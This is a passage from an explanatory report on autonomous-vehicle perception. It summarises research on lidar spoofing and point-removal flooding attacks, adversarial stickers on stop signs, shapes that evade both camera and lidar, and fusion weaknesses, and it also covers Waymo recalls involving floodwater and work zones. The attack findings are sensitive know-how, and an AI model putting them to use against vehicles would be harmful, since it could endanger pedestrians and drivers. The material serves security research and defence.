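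NHTSA has asked Tesla for detection distances and speed accuracy in fog, smoke and glare for each sensor arrangement it used from 2020 to 2026. That period includes cars with and without radar, so the answers could show how much detection range in fog Tesla lost by removing radar, and whether better cameras and software have since restored it.

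## Lidar returns that are missing or false

Lidar measures distance directly, which a camera-only car can't do, but it works only if enough of each laser pulse comes back. Some surfaces absorb the pulse or send it elsewhere, and fog or spray can reflect it back too early. An attacker can also send false echoes, because the sensor can't easily distinguish its own light from light sent by another source.

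### Surfaces that return little light

In clear air, the strength of the echo from a matt surface that fills the beam is proportional to

ρ cos θ/d²,

where ρ is the share of the light that the surface reflects, θ the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and d the distance. The maximum range is therefore proportional to the square root of ρ. Suppose a lidar can just detect a surface that reflects 80% of its light at 200 m. It could detect one that reflects 5% only within 50 m. Most automotive lidars use infrared light, so an object that looks black may still reflect their pulses well, or it may not. A person sees a black car as a dark shape against a lighter road. In a point cloud the same car may be only a gap, and open sky leaves a gap too.

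A mirror-like surface, such as the side of a polished tanker, reflects the pulse in a single direction. If no light returns, the tanker is missing from the point cloud. If the pulse then hits a wall and comes back the same way, the lidar measures the whole path. If the tanker is 20 m away and the wall is 15 m from the tanker, the lidar reports a point 35 m away, which appears to be behind the tanker. Standing water can hide the road surface in the same way.

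Window glass reflects only about 8% of the light that strikes it head-on, and almost all of the rest passes through. The lidar may therefore miss a glass door and report the room behind it. A thin object also returns a weak echo because it blocks only part of the beam. If the beam is 15 cm wide at 50 m, a cable 1 cm thick across its middle intercepts about 8% of the light. The rest continues to whatever is behind the cable, and a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo will report the background.

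### Fog, spray and exhaust

Fog weakens the pulse on its way out and on its way back, which multiplies the echo's strength by a further factor of e^(−2βd), with the same β as for cameras. In fog with 60 m visibility (β = 0.05 per metre), an echo from 60 m away has 0.25% of the strength it would have in clear air. The table shows the range of the lidar described above.

| Light reflected by the surface | Range in clear air | Range in fog with 60 m visibility |
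|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 m | 35 m |
| 10% | 71 m | 23 m |
| 5% | 50 m | 19 m |

In this fog, the lidar would fail to detect even a pale surface beyond 35 m, although a person could still make out a black object at 60 m. A laser ten times as strong could detect the pale surface at 632 m in clear air, but at only 51 m in the fog.

The calculation leaves out light reflected back by the droplets, which can create false points close to the car. Spray behind a lorry and exhaust on a cold day are dense patches of droplets, so they can return a compact cluster of points that resembles a solid object and moves with the vehicle. Some lidars record several echoes from each pulse, and the software can favor the last one, because some light usually gets through a plume to the solid surface behind it. But the same rule would discard the echo from a real cable in front of a wall.

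### Why false echoes work

Lidar calculates distance as half an echo's delay times the speed of light (d = ct/2), so an echo that seems to arrive 100 nanoseconds early makes an object appear 15 m too close. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a new lidar chip, explains that a conventional receiver can't distinguish a real echo from other light that arrives during the measurement. Sensor spoofing exploits this with false signals that make a sensor report objects that are absent or miss objects that are present. A false echo can move a point closer or farther along the beam, but not sideways.

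Lidar spoofing uses infrared pulses, which people can't see, to create false points that the software may treat as normal. Human eyes can't be fooled in this way because they don't time the light they receive. A bright light can dazzle a driver, but the driver notices the glare.

### Adding objects

In the first demonstration, in 2015, researchers replayed a lidar's own pulses to it and created false points farther from the lidar than the replaying device. In 2017, another team created false points closer than its device, but only about ten of them. Neither team showed that a driving system would mistake the points for an obstacle.

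In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether false lidar points could make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect a nonexistent obstacle about 5 m ahead. They used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Simple patterns such as a false wall all failed, probably because the false points covered only 8 degrees of the view, while a real car that close covers about 15 degrees.

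The researchers then searched for arrangements of points that would fool Apollo's object detector. An input altered on purpose so that a learned model misreads it is called an adversarial example. A standard optimisation method succeeded 30% of the time, and combining it with a broader search raised this to about 75%. The search assumed full access to the software. The researchers tested the effects on driving only in a simulator, using recorded data, where the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another from leaving a traffic light.

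*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports an attack that could place up to 200 false points without access to the detector's inner workings. It also proposes a defence based on shadows. A real car blocks the pulses that hit it, so the lidar should record almost nothing behind it. A false car made of few points leaves gaps where the lidar still records echoes from the road beyond, which shows that nothing solid is there.

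That defence assumed that attackers could not produce a dense, accurate shape. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) placed more than 6,000 false points in chosen shapes across over 80 degrees of the VLP-16's view. Imitating a nearby car takes only about 2,000. A false shape this dense can cast its own shadow, because a pulse that produces a false point nearby no longer produces a real one farther away. The result also undercut a later shadow check called Shadow-Catcher. But of the seven lidars they tested for injection, only the VLP-16 allowed such control, so shadow checks may still be useful with newer sensors.

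### Random timing and coded pulses

To place a false point precisely, an attacker has to know when the lidar will fire. Many newer lidars vary their firing times at random, a feature their makers introduced to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. If the attacker's prediction is off by 10 nanoseconds, the false point shifts by 1.5 m, so a false car breaks up into scattered points.

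Sato and colleagues used their measurements to simulate the effect on five object detectors. Without random timing, injecting a false car succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the detector. With the random timing of five real lidars, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%.

The training data made a larger difference. The researchers tested versions of one detector, PointPillars, trained on five datasets. With random timing, attacks using false cars still succeeded 100% of the time against the version trained on the nuScenes dataset and 90% against the one trained on Lyft's, but only 16% against the version trained on Waymo's and 10% against Apollo's. The nuScenes and Lyft versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made them easier to deceive with false points than the Waymo and Apollo versions, but harder to blind by removing real ones.

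Sato and colleagues recommend making the timing as random as possible, though their results do not consistently support this. The attack's success rate against the version of PointPillars trained on KITTI was 2% when the random timing typically shifted points by 1.5 m, but 60% when it shifted them by up to 191 m. This may be because Sato and colleagues counted any detection overlapping the intended position as a success, even if the scattered points no longer resembled a car.

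Coded pulses are a second defence. One of the lidars, the Hesai XT32, sends a pair of pulses for each measurement and seems to accept only echoes with the right gap between them. Random false pulses matched the gap often enough to create 113 points, which can be enough for a detector to report a car. This simple coding therefore reduced the success of false-object attacks by only 3% on average.

A more complex code would need more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the total power. If the lidar divides the same energy among N pulses, its range falls by a factor of about √N. A lidar that reaches 200 m with one pulse per measurement would reach about 141 m with two and 100 m with four.

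### Removing real objects

Hiding a pedestrian is more dangerous than inventing one, because the car may not brake. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that removes real obstacles from the point cloud. False echoes make the obstacle seem so close to the lidar that the sensor discards the points, because readings at very short range are unreliable. The attack removed about 4,000 points. The researchers tested it on a moving vehicle, but only at speeds up to 5 km/h and from up to 10 m away, and driving software did not control the vehicle.

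Like precise injection, this attack depends on predicting when the lidar will send its pulses, so random timing prevents it. Sato and colleagues found a cruder attack that needs no such prediction. It floods the receiver with so many pulses that a false one interferes with almost every measurement, which scatters the real object's points at random distances. In a test with a stationary lidar, the attack caused Apollo's detector to miss five real cars for more than ten seconds.

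The same researchers simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. When the flooding attack began at least 18 m from the obstacle, the car crashed in all ten trials with each of three lidars, including one with random timing. It never crashed with the XT32, because the flood removed too few points from this lidar's coded measurements to make the driving system lose the obstacle. Coding therefore worked much better against attacks that remove points than against those that inject false ones.

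Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame this protection with an improved flooding attack, presented in 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The attack used partial knowledge of the lidar's scan timing and sent so many pulses that enough of them matched the code by chance. In stationary tests, it removed at least 96% of the points in the target area from two lidars with coded pulses. Over 15 seconds, the detector missed a real car 12 m away 98% of the time.

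### Tests on a moving car

The 2025 experiments also tested whether spoofing would be practical against traffic. On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian who stood 2 m to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 m from the roadside device. The researchers tested six speeds up to 60 km/h and found no clear sign that higher speeds made the attack less effective.

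The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The car was travelling at 60 km/h during the attacks. The two lidars ran with different detectors, so the table does not compare the sensors directly.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, attack | Random timing, no attack | Coded pulses, attack | Coded pulses, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
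| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

With the lidar that uses random timing, the detector always registered the pedestrian between 20 and 40 m when there was no attack, and almost never did during one. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 m. A car whose system needs half a second to react would travel another 8 m before braking, so it would detect the pedestrian too late to stop.

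The evidence that the attack works on the coded lidar is weaker. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 m and probably had some effect between 30 and 40 m. At 20 to 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the test mostly shows that the detector performed poorly at that range.

The researchers also attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before an inflatable car. During the attack, it drove into the car at a speed the researchers had limited to 5 km/h. The software missed the car because the sensor had replaced the real points with false ones. A false wall made the same vehicle brake from 15 km/h and stay stopped for as long as the attack continued. The lidar in these tests was an older model without random timing or coded pulses. The software grouped nearby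 points into obstacles with a fixed rule, so the failures did not depend on a weakness in a learned detector.

No test combined high speed with driving software in control, and the researchers assumed a straight, flat road. They see no major technical obstacle to an attack on public roads, though their system is expensive. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), another security paper, argues, however, that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aim and timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The 2025 tests weaken this argument, since flooding needs less precise timing and the aim stayed accurate at 60 km/h.

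All these attacks were research experiments, and they don't show how a commercial robotaxi would respond. Sato and colleagues could not test Waymo's lidars, which are not for sale, and they acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences. They warned companies that use lidar before publishing the 2025 results.

### Detecting an attack and recovering

Unlike precise spoofing, flooding leaves randomly scattered points that rarely occur in normal driving, so software should be able to detect the attack even when it can't recover the hidden object. Sato and colleagues recommend checking for these points and slowing down when they appear. A 2025 journal article by the same team (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, *From Lab to Road*) also covers detection.

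Recovering the hidden object is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that a flooded point cloud is almost pure noise, with too little structure to reconstruct the scene. It proposes using the full waveform, the record of how the returning light varies over time. This record may still contain the real echo, which the lidar loses when it reduces each measurement to a point.

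The chip described in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* is designed to reject false light before it becomes a point, by choosing new random parameters for every shot. The design allows for an attacker who knows how the defence works but can't predict those choices. Older coded pulses had to meet a less demanding standard because they were meant to prevent accidental interference, not deliberate attacks. The chip may still not protect against every kind of false signal. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigates electromagnetic interference that affects a lidar's internal circuits, including the parts that steer the beam, without using light.

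Other sensors on the car can also expose false lidar data. Many driving systems work out where the car is by matching lidar scans to one another or to a map, and false points can spoil the match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such an attack and detects it by comparing the result with the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If the scans indicate a sideways jump that the inertial sensors didn't register, the scans are probably wrong. This check protects the car's estimate of its own position, but it can't recover objects missing from the scans, such as a pedestrian.

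A camera might still detect that pedestrian, or show that a false wall is not there. Sato and colleagues think combining sensors helps but is far from a sufficient defence, partly because many automated driving systems depend so heavily on lidar. An attacker might also deceive both sensors at once, though *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) tests this only in simulation. When the sensors disagree, the safest response is usually to slow down or stop. But this lets an attacker block traffic just by making the lidar's data unusable, without creating a convincing false object.

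## Objects and signs designed to mislead

An attacker can also mislead a driving system by changing an object's appearance or shape, without sending the system any signals. Laser spoofing requires a device that stays aimed at a moving car, but a printed sign or specially shaped object needs no aiming or power and may affect every passing car that runs the same software. Most research on such objects concerns adversarial examples, a category that also includes the false lidar points researchers arranged to fool Apollo's detector.

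### What makes an input adversarial

Let x be an image, y the correct answer and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ in S,

where S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For a digital image, S often limits how much the brightness of any pixel can change, so that people hardly notice. For a sticker, S might allow any printable pattern within a certain area, and for a shaped object, it might limit how far each point on the surface can move. Fog that makes a model fail is not an adversarial example, because nobody chose it to maximise the error.

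A simple model shows why the direction of each pixel change matters so much. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the total by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. If the attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of the weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 1, a hundred times as much, even though each pixel changes by the same amount as before. Neural networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

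An attacker who knows the model's inner workings can calculate the best directions in which to change the input. An attacker without that knowledge can design the change against a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

For a physical object, the attacker can't set the pixels directly. The change has to work from many distances and angles and in different lighting, so the attacker maximises the average loss

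max E[L(f(t(x, δ)), y)], with δ in S,

where t is a viewing condition drawn at random and E is the average over all such conditions.

Misleading a driving system with an altered sign is much harder in three-dimensional space. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 15 pixels at 50 m and 75 pixels at 10 m. A fine pattern blurs at 50 m, and a coarse one must still work at 10 m. Printers can't reproduce every color, and sunlight changes how the printed colors look. The car also takes many images as it approaches, its tracker may discard brief errors, and another type of sensor may detect the object.

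However, three-dimensional space also gives an attacker new options. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's point cloud. Because a moving car sees an object from a changing angle, an attacker can make the object seem to move.

### Stickers on stop signs

The best-known physical example is a real stop sign to which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues added black and white stickers. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that a classifier gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) identifies that answer as a speed limit sign. It also describes the stop sign as one of two results that contradicted critics' earlier claim that physical attacks would not survive realistic changes of view.

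The critics' second objection, in their reply *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), was that altered stop signs did not fool standard object detectors at the time. A classifier only has to name the sign in an image, but a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in the scene. Researchers later developed attacks on detectors too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed limit signs.

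These results did not show how many ordinary cars were vulnerable. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks used stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two public detectors. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign three times each, driving at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park.

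Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. One of the three attacks had previously fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four models in these tests.

### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the cars store signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there. These cars seem to store a detected sign with its location and discard it only after passing that point.

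To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work during the whole approach. A false sign has to work only once. Suppose the car has m opportunities to detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability f₁, f₂ and so on. Wang and colleagues estimate the overall success rates as

hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

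With five opportunities, a sticker that succeeds 80% of the time at each hides the sign in only 33% of approaches, while a false sign that succeeds 20% of the time at each appears in 67%. The researchers applied the formulas to the three hiding attacks, this time designing each attack against the detector it targeted. One hid a stop sign in 87% of images on average, but its estimated success against a car with memory was 45%. For the other two, success fell from 57% to 7% and from 48% to 5%.

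Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, though. The stickers fooled only one model, which does remember signs, and the one model without this memory resisted every attack. The hiding formula also assumes that a sticker's success at one moment is independent of its success at the next. If a sticker works throughout the approach in 80% of lighting conditions and never works in the rest, it hides the sign 80% of the time, not the 33% that the formula gives. The road tests fit this pattern better, since every combination had the same result in all three runs.

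The tests may also have favored the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph (48 km/h), so it has far fewer chances to detect the sign at the higher speed. With only three runs, a sticker that worked 60% of the time would still fail every time in about 6% of such tests.

Even so, a sticker that fools a published detector will probably not fool most cars. The consequences of fooling a car would also vary. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it stopped. An automated driving system with a map of stop signs would have a second source of information, but the experiment could not test this because it used temporary signs on a car park roof.

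### One shape for two sensors

Stickers barely affect lidar, because they change an object's colour but not its shape. Many engineers have therefore assumed that combining cameras with lidar would protect a car, since an attacker would have to fool both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) by optimising an object's shape so that detectors for both sensors would miss it.

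They used detectors from Apollo and Autoware, the open-source driving systems described in the previous section, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the software. They inserted three altered objects (a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car) into 100 recorded road scenes. An attack counted as successful only if both the camera detector and the lidar detector missed the object, so no rule for combining their results could have recovered it. The success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench, and at least 91% for the toy car.

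The altered objects looked only slightly deformed, and 105 people in an online study found the altered cone about as unsuspicious as an ordinary one. Random deformations of a similar size hid the object from both detectors in only 8% of scenes, so a cone battered by traffic would usually still be detectable.

Averaging over different positions during the design also raised the success rate at distances of 5 to 35 m from about 80% to 96%. In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

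The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a lidar around a full-size altered cube, and the lidar detector detected it in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box. They lost access to the car before they could test a camera on it, so they placed an altered cone less than a sixth of full size in front of a camera and a lidar in the laboratory. The combined system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered one at only two. The experiments show that one shape can evade both kinds of detector, but not that a full-size object would do so on a real road. The tests did not include radar, which might have detected the object.

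### Camouflage that seems to move

A changing viewpoint is an obstacle for a misleading sticker on a sign, but *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to create the illusion of motion. The paper presents a fixed pattern for a vehicle's body that looks different from each angle, so that a passing car's camera detector places the vehicle a little farther to one side in each frame.

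A tracker might ignore one misplaced box, but here the errors all point the same way. Over three frames, the detected position shifted by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and then 0.52 m. If the frames were half a second apart, the tracker would calculate a sideways speed of

(0.52 − 0.12)/1.0 = 0.4 m/s.

The prediction software then forecasts that the vehicle will cut in, and the car brakes. The camouflage produces a false motion for a correctly labeled vehicle, whereas in Tempe the software discarded a real sideways motion because the object's label kept changing.

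Ju and colleagues tested the pattern by adding it to vehicles in recorded scenes and feeding the results to two versions of the tracking, prediction and planning software. In scenes not used to design the pattern, it caused hard braking (at least 3 m/s²) in an average of 55% of cases with one version and 62% with the other. The success rate of "up to 87.5%" in the abstract refers to seven of eight scenes involving vans, the same eight on which the researchers had optimised the pattern.

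The pattern's effect also depended heavily on the detector. A pattern optimised for one detector shifted the estimated position by 0.43 to 0.68 m in the third frame, but by no more than 0.13 m when a different detector processed the images. An attacker would therefore need to know which detector the car uses, or have a very similar one. Ju and colleagues did not test a painted vehicle on a road. A car with lidar would also directly measure where the vehicle's body was, though the researchers warn that combining sensors doesn't remove the weakness entirely.

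### What radar adds to a disturbed camera

Radar might help guard against such patterns, since paint hardly affects it, but that depends on how the software uses it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of combining camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They used recorded scenes and altered the data from one sensor at a time. They simulated various kinds of blur and a distorting lens in the camera images. In the radar data, they gave points the wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones.

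Disturbing the camera did far more damage. Strong blur reduced the average precision of one object detection method, CRN, from 0.47 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced it only from 0.58 to 0.56. (The starting values differ between the two sets of tests, so only the changes are comparable.)

Depth estimates worsened more. With the mildest vertical motion blur, one method's average error rose by 251%, which the paper presents as if it applied to depth estimation in general. Another method's error roughly doubled, and the third's rose by less than 50%. Radar distances that were wrong by 200% raised the first method's error by only 13%.

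The disturbances were not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because Zhou and colleagues did not optimise them against any of the methods. An optimised attack could do more harm, and an optimised attack on the radar might narrow the gap between the sensors. The results also don't show how a commercial car would behave.

Adding radar may not help much. Zhou and colleagues explain that the object detection methods usually look for possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. If the camera misses a car, the software may discard the radar points that could have revealed it. Such a method can withstand bad radar data because it hardly relies on radar, but this also leaves it with little to fall back on when the camera fails.

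### When two sensors fail together

The usual argument for a second sensor is that both would have to fail at once. Weast (2020) quantifies this argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a white paper from Intel. If two independent subsystems each fail with probability p, they fail together with probability p². Weast takes the chance that a human driver causes an injury crash in one hour of driving as p = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two independent subsystems that each failed this often would fail together with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, 50,000 times lower.

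Weast distinguishes redundancy from independence. Sensors that feed one combined estimate may overlap, but the estimate can still depend on all of them. Weast proposes building one subsystem that can drive with cameras alone and another that can drive with radar and lidar alone. This would avoid the problem in the methods Zhou and colleagues tested, where the software searches for objects in the camera image first. But separate hardware and software don't guarantee that failures are independent, and in the white paper Weast assumes they are without measuring it.

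In general, the probability that subsystems A and B both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If A and B each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is p² only if the failure of A makes the failure of B no more likely. Heavy spray can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. Two detectors may both miss an unusual vehicle because the company that trained them had no recordings of one. For the cone designed by Cao and colleagues, the probability that B fails when A fails is close to 1.

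Suppose each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, so p = 10⁻⁴ per hour, the target that Weast suggests. Let c be the share of each subsystem's failures that come from a cause affecting both. The probability that they fail together is then approximately

cp + (1 − c)²p².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail, per hour | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
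| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 million hours |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 990,000 hours |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |

Weast's goal for the whole system is 10 million hours between failures. The pair of subsystems misses that goal if even one failure in a thousand has a common cause. Redundancy therefore helps far less than p² implies, but it is still worth having. Even if 1% of failures have a common cause, the pair fails a hundred times less often than either subsystem alone.

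The assumption of independence also makes testing look easier than it is. Weast argues that a company could confirm each subsystem's failure rate separately in a few months with 100 cars, instead of testing the whole system for 10 million hours. But separate tests don't measure how often the subsystems fail together. If 0.1% of one subsystem's failures are shared, the company would need about 1,000 of its failures, on average, to observe one shared failure. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 10 million hours of driving.

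Deliberate attacks make the calculation even less useful, because an attacker looks for causes of error that affect both sensors. In the simulation by Khan and Hasan, matching false data for the camera and the lidar produced a false detection in 342 of 400 trials. A check that only compares the two sensors would not detect such an attack. Khan and colleagues surveyed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found only six that targeted the fusion stage. They also note that papers often recommend fusion as a defence against a new attack without testing whether it works.

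### Whether people are immune

Two experiments suggest that human vision is not completely immune to adversarial examples, although people easily recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it. In one, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers had optimised the changes to deceive a group of neural networks.

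The changes made people's answers less accurate. When an image belonged to neither category, people chose the one the attack favored somewhat more often than chance. As a control, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped changes were the same size but had much less effect, so lower image quality alone did not cause the errors.

The short viewing time may have kept people from resisting the changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people pairs of altered images and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat, even when neither showed a cat. If the changes had no influence, people would choose each image half the time. They chose the one altered toward "cat" reliably more than half the time,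 even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or 0.8% of the range.

In both experiments, the altered images shifted people's forced choices only modestly, to rates much closer to chance than to reliable deception. People did not start to see cats in pictures of other things. The same kind of change can make a neural network confidently give a wrong answer, so networks are much more vulnerable than people, although people are not immune.

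The comparison somewhat favours people, however, because the researchers designed the changes to fool neural networks and then tested them on people. Transfer attacks of this kind mostly failed on the cars tested by Wang and colleagues. Researchers can calculate the most damaging change for a network whose inner workings they know, but nobody can do this for a human brain, so the experiments can't show how well people would resist an image optimised for them.

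## Flooded roads, closed lanes and school buses

Waymo recalled its robotaxis several times between December 2025 and November 2026 because they had driven into floodwater, into closed lanes and past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Nobody had tampered with the water, traffic cones or buses, and in most of the incidents the cars seem to have detected what was in front of them.

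To act correctly, the software has to sense that an object is there, interpret it (for example, work out that a row of cones closes a lane), and choose a suitable action. The table shows which step seems to have failed in each incident. Some entries are inferences, because Waymo's filings do not always separate these steps.

| Incident | Sensing | Interpretation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, San Antonio, April 2026 | Detected the water | Recognised that it might be impassable | Slowed but drove in |
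| Closed ramps, Phoenix, April 2026 | Unclear | Did not recognise the closure | Drove past the signs |
| Coned-off lanes, Bay Area, May 2026 | Probably detected the cones | May not have recognised the closure | May have ranked other hazards higher |
| Officer's stop signal, May 2026 | Detected the signal, then lost sight of the officer | Recognised the signal at first | Moved off without a new signal |
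| Police traffic break, Bay Area, November 2026 | Probably detected the patrol cars | Probably did not recognise their purpose | Tried to pass |
| School bus, Atlanta, September 2025 | Signals may have been out of view at first | Unclear | Drove around the bus |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Detected the bus | Wrongly judged that the car was in its way | Moved off too early |
| School bus, Austin, January 2026 | Detected the bus | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Followed the answer |

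### Standing water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

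The car's sensors can detect the surface of floodwater far more easily than the road beneath it. A laser pulse from a lidar 2 m above the road meets water 20 m ahead at an angle of less than 6 degrees to the surface. At that angle, calm water reflects about 54% of the light, nearly all of it away from the car. The rest enters the water, where every 10 cm absorbs about half of the remaining light at the near-infrared wavelengths many lidars use. If the water is 30 cm deep, the slanting path down to the road and back is about 90 cm long, and only 0.2% of the light that enters would return to the surface. Mud would block even more. Radar waves barely penetrate water, and a camera mostly records a brown surface or a reflection of the sky.

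Software could instead infer the depth from a map that records the road's height. Still water is level, so if its edge lies where the road is at 10.0 m and the road ahead dips to 9.6 m, the water is 40 cm deep at the lowest point. On a 2% slope, misplacing the edge by 2 m changes the estimated depth by only 4 cm. The method fails if the map's heights are wrong or the current has washed away part of the road. Waymo's filing does not mention using it. Human drivers make a rougher estimate from how much of a kerb, a signpost or another car's wheels is under water.

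A small error in estimating water depth can matter a great deal. If a watertight car is 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide, each 10 cm of its body below the surface supports about 900 kg. If the car weighs 2.2 tonnes and its floor is 17 cm above the road, it would float in about 42 cm of water and lose much of its grip well before that.

The car therefore needs a rule for acting when it can't tell how deep the water is. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the loss if the car drives into deep water, and c the cost of stopping. Stopping is the better choice whenever

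pL > c.

If losing control in a flood is 100 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop even when the chance of losing control is just above 1%. Slowing down helps in a shallow puddle but does little for a car that is about to float. The filing does not explain why the defect affected only higher-speed roads, but the software may have given more weight there to the risk that another vehicle would hit a stationary car.

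On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. This interim remedy did not change how the cars respond to water. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

People also drive into floodwater and have trouble judging its depth. Comparing them with Waymo would require knowing how often each encounters a flooded road and how often each drives in. The filing describes one incident and omits the number of encounters, so it can't support that comparison.

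### Freeway work zones

The software had detected a possible danger in the flood, but it was less clear whether the cars on the freeways detected that a lane or ramp was closed. Waymo's June filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. The recall covers 3,871 fifth-generation systems that can drive on freeways without a human.

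Waymo says the cars in the Phoenix incidents did not recognise the ramp closure signs. This could mean that the software missed the signs, or that it detected them but did not work out what they meant. In the Bay Area, Waymo says, the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

Traffic cones show the difference between detecting an object and interpreting it. An occupancy grid records only which parts of the road are filled, so it would show a line of cones as small obstacles with gaps wide enough for a car. The gaps are off limits only because people use a line of cones to mark a closed lane.

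The "and/or" in Waymo's explanation makes sense if the planner weighs hazards against each other, because recognition and ranking then affect the same decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner assigns a penalty of 5 to staying behind a hazard, and a penalty of 10 to entering a closed lane, multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed. If the software estimates that probability at 40%, the penalty for entering is 4 and the car changes lanes. Tripling the 10 to 30 raises the result to 12 and keeps the car out. But at another closed lane, where the software estimates the probability at only 15%, the result is 4.5 even with the tripled penalty, and the car enters. A better ranking therefore can't fully make up for poor recognition.

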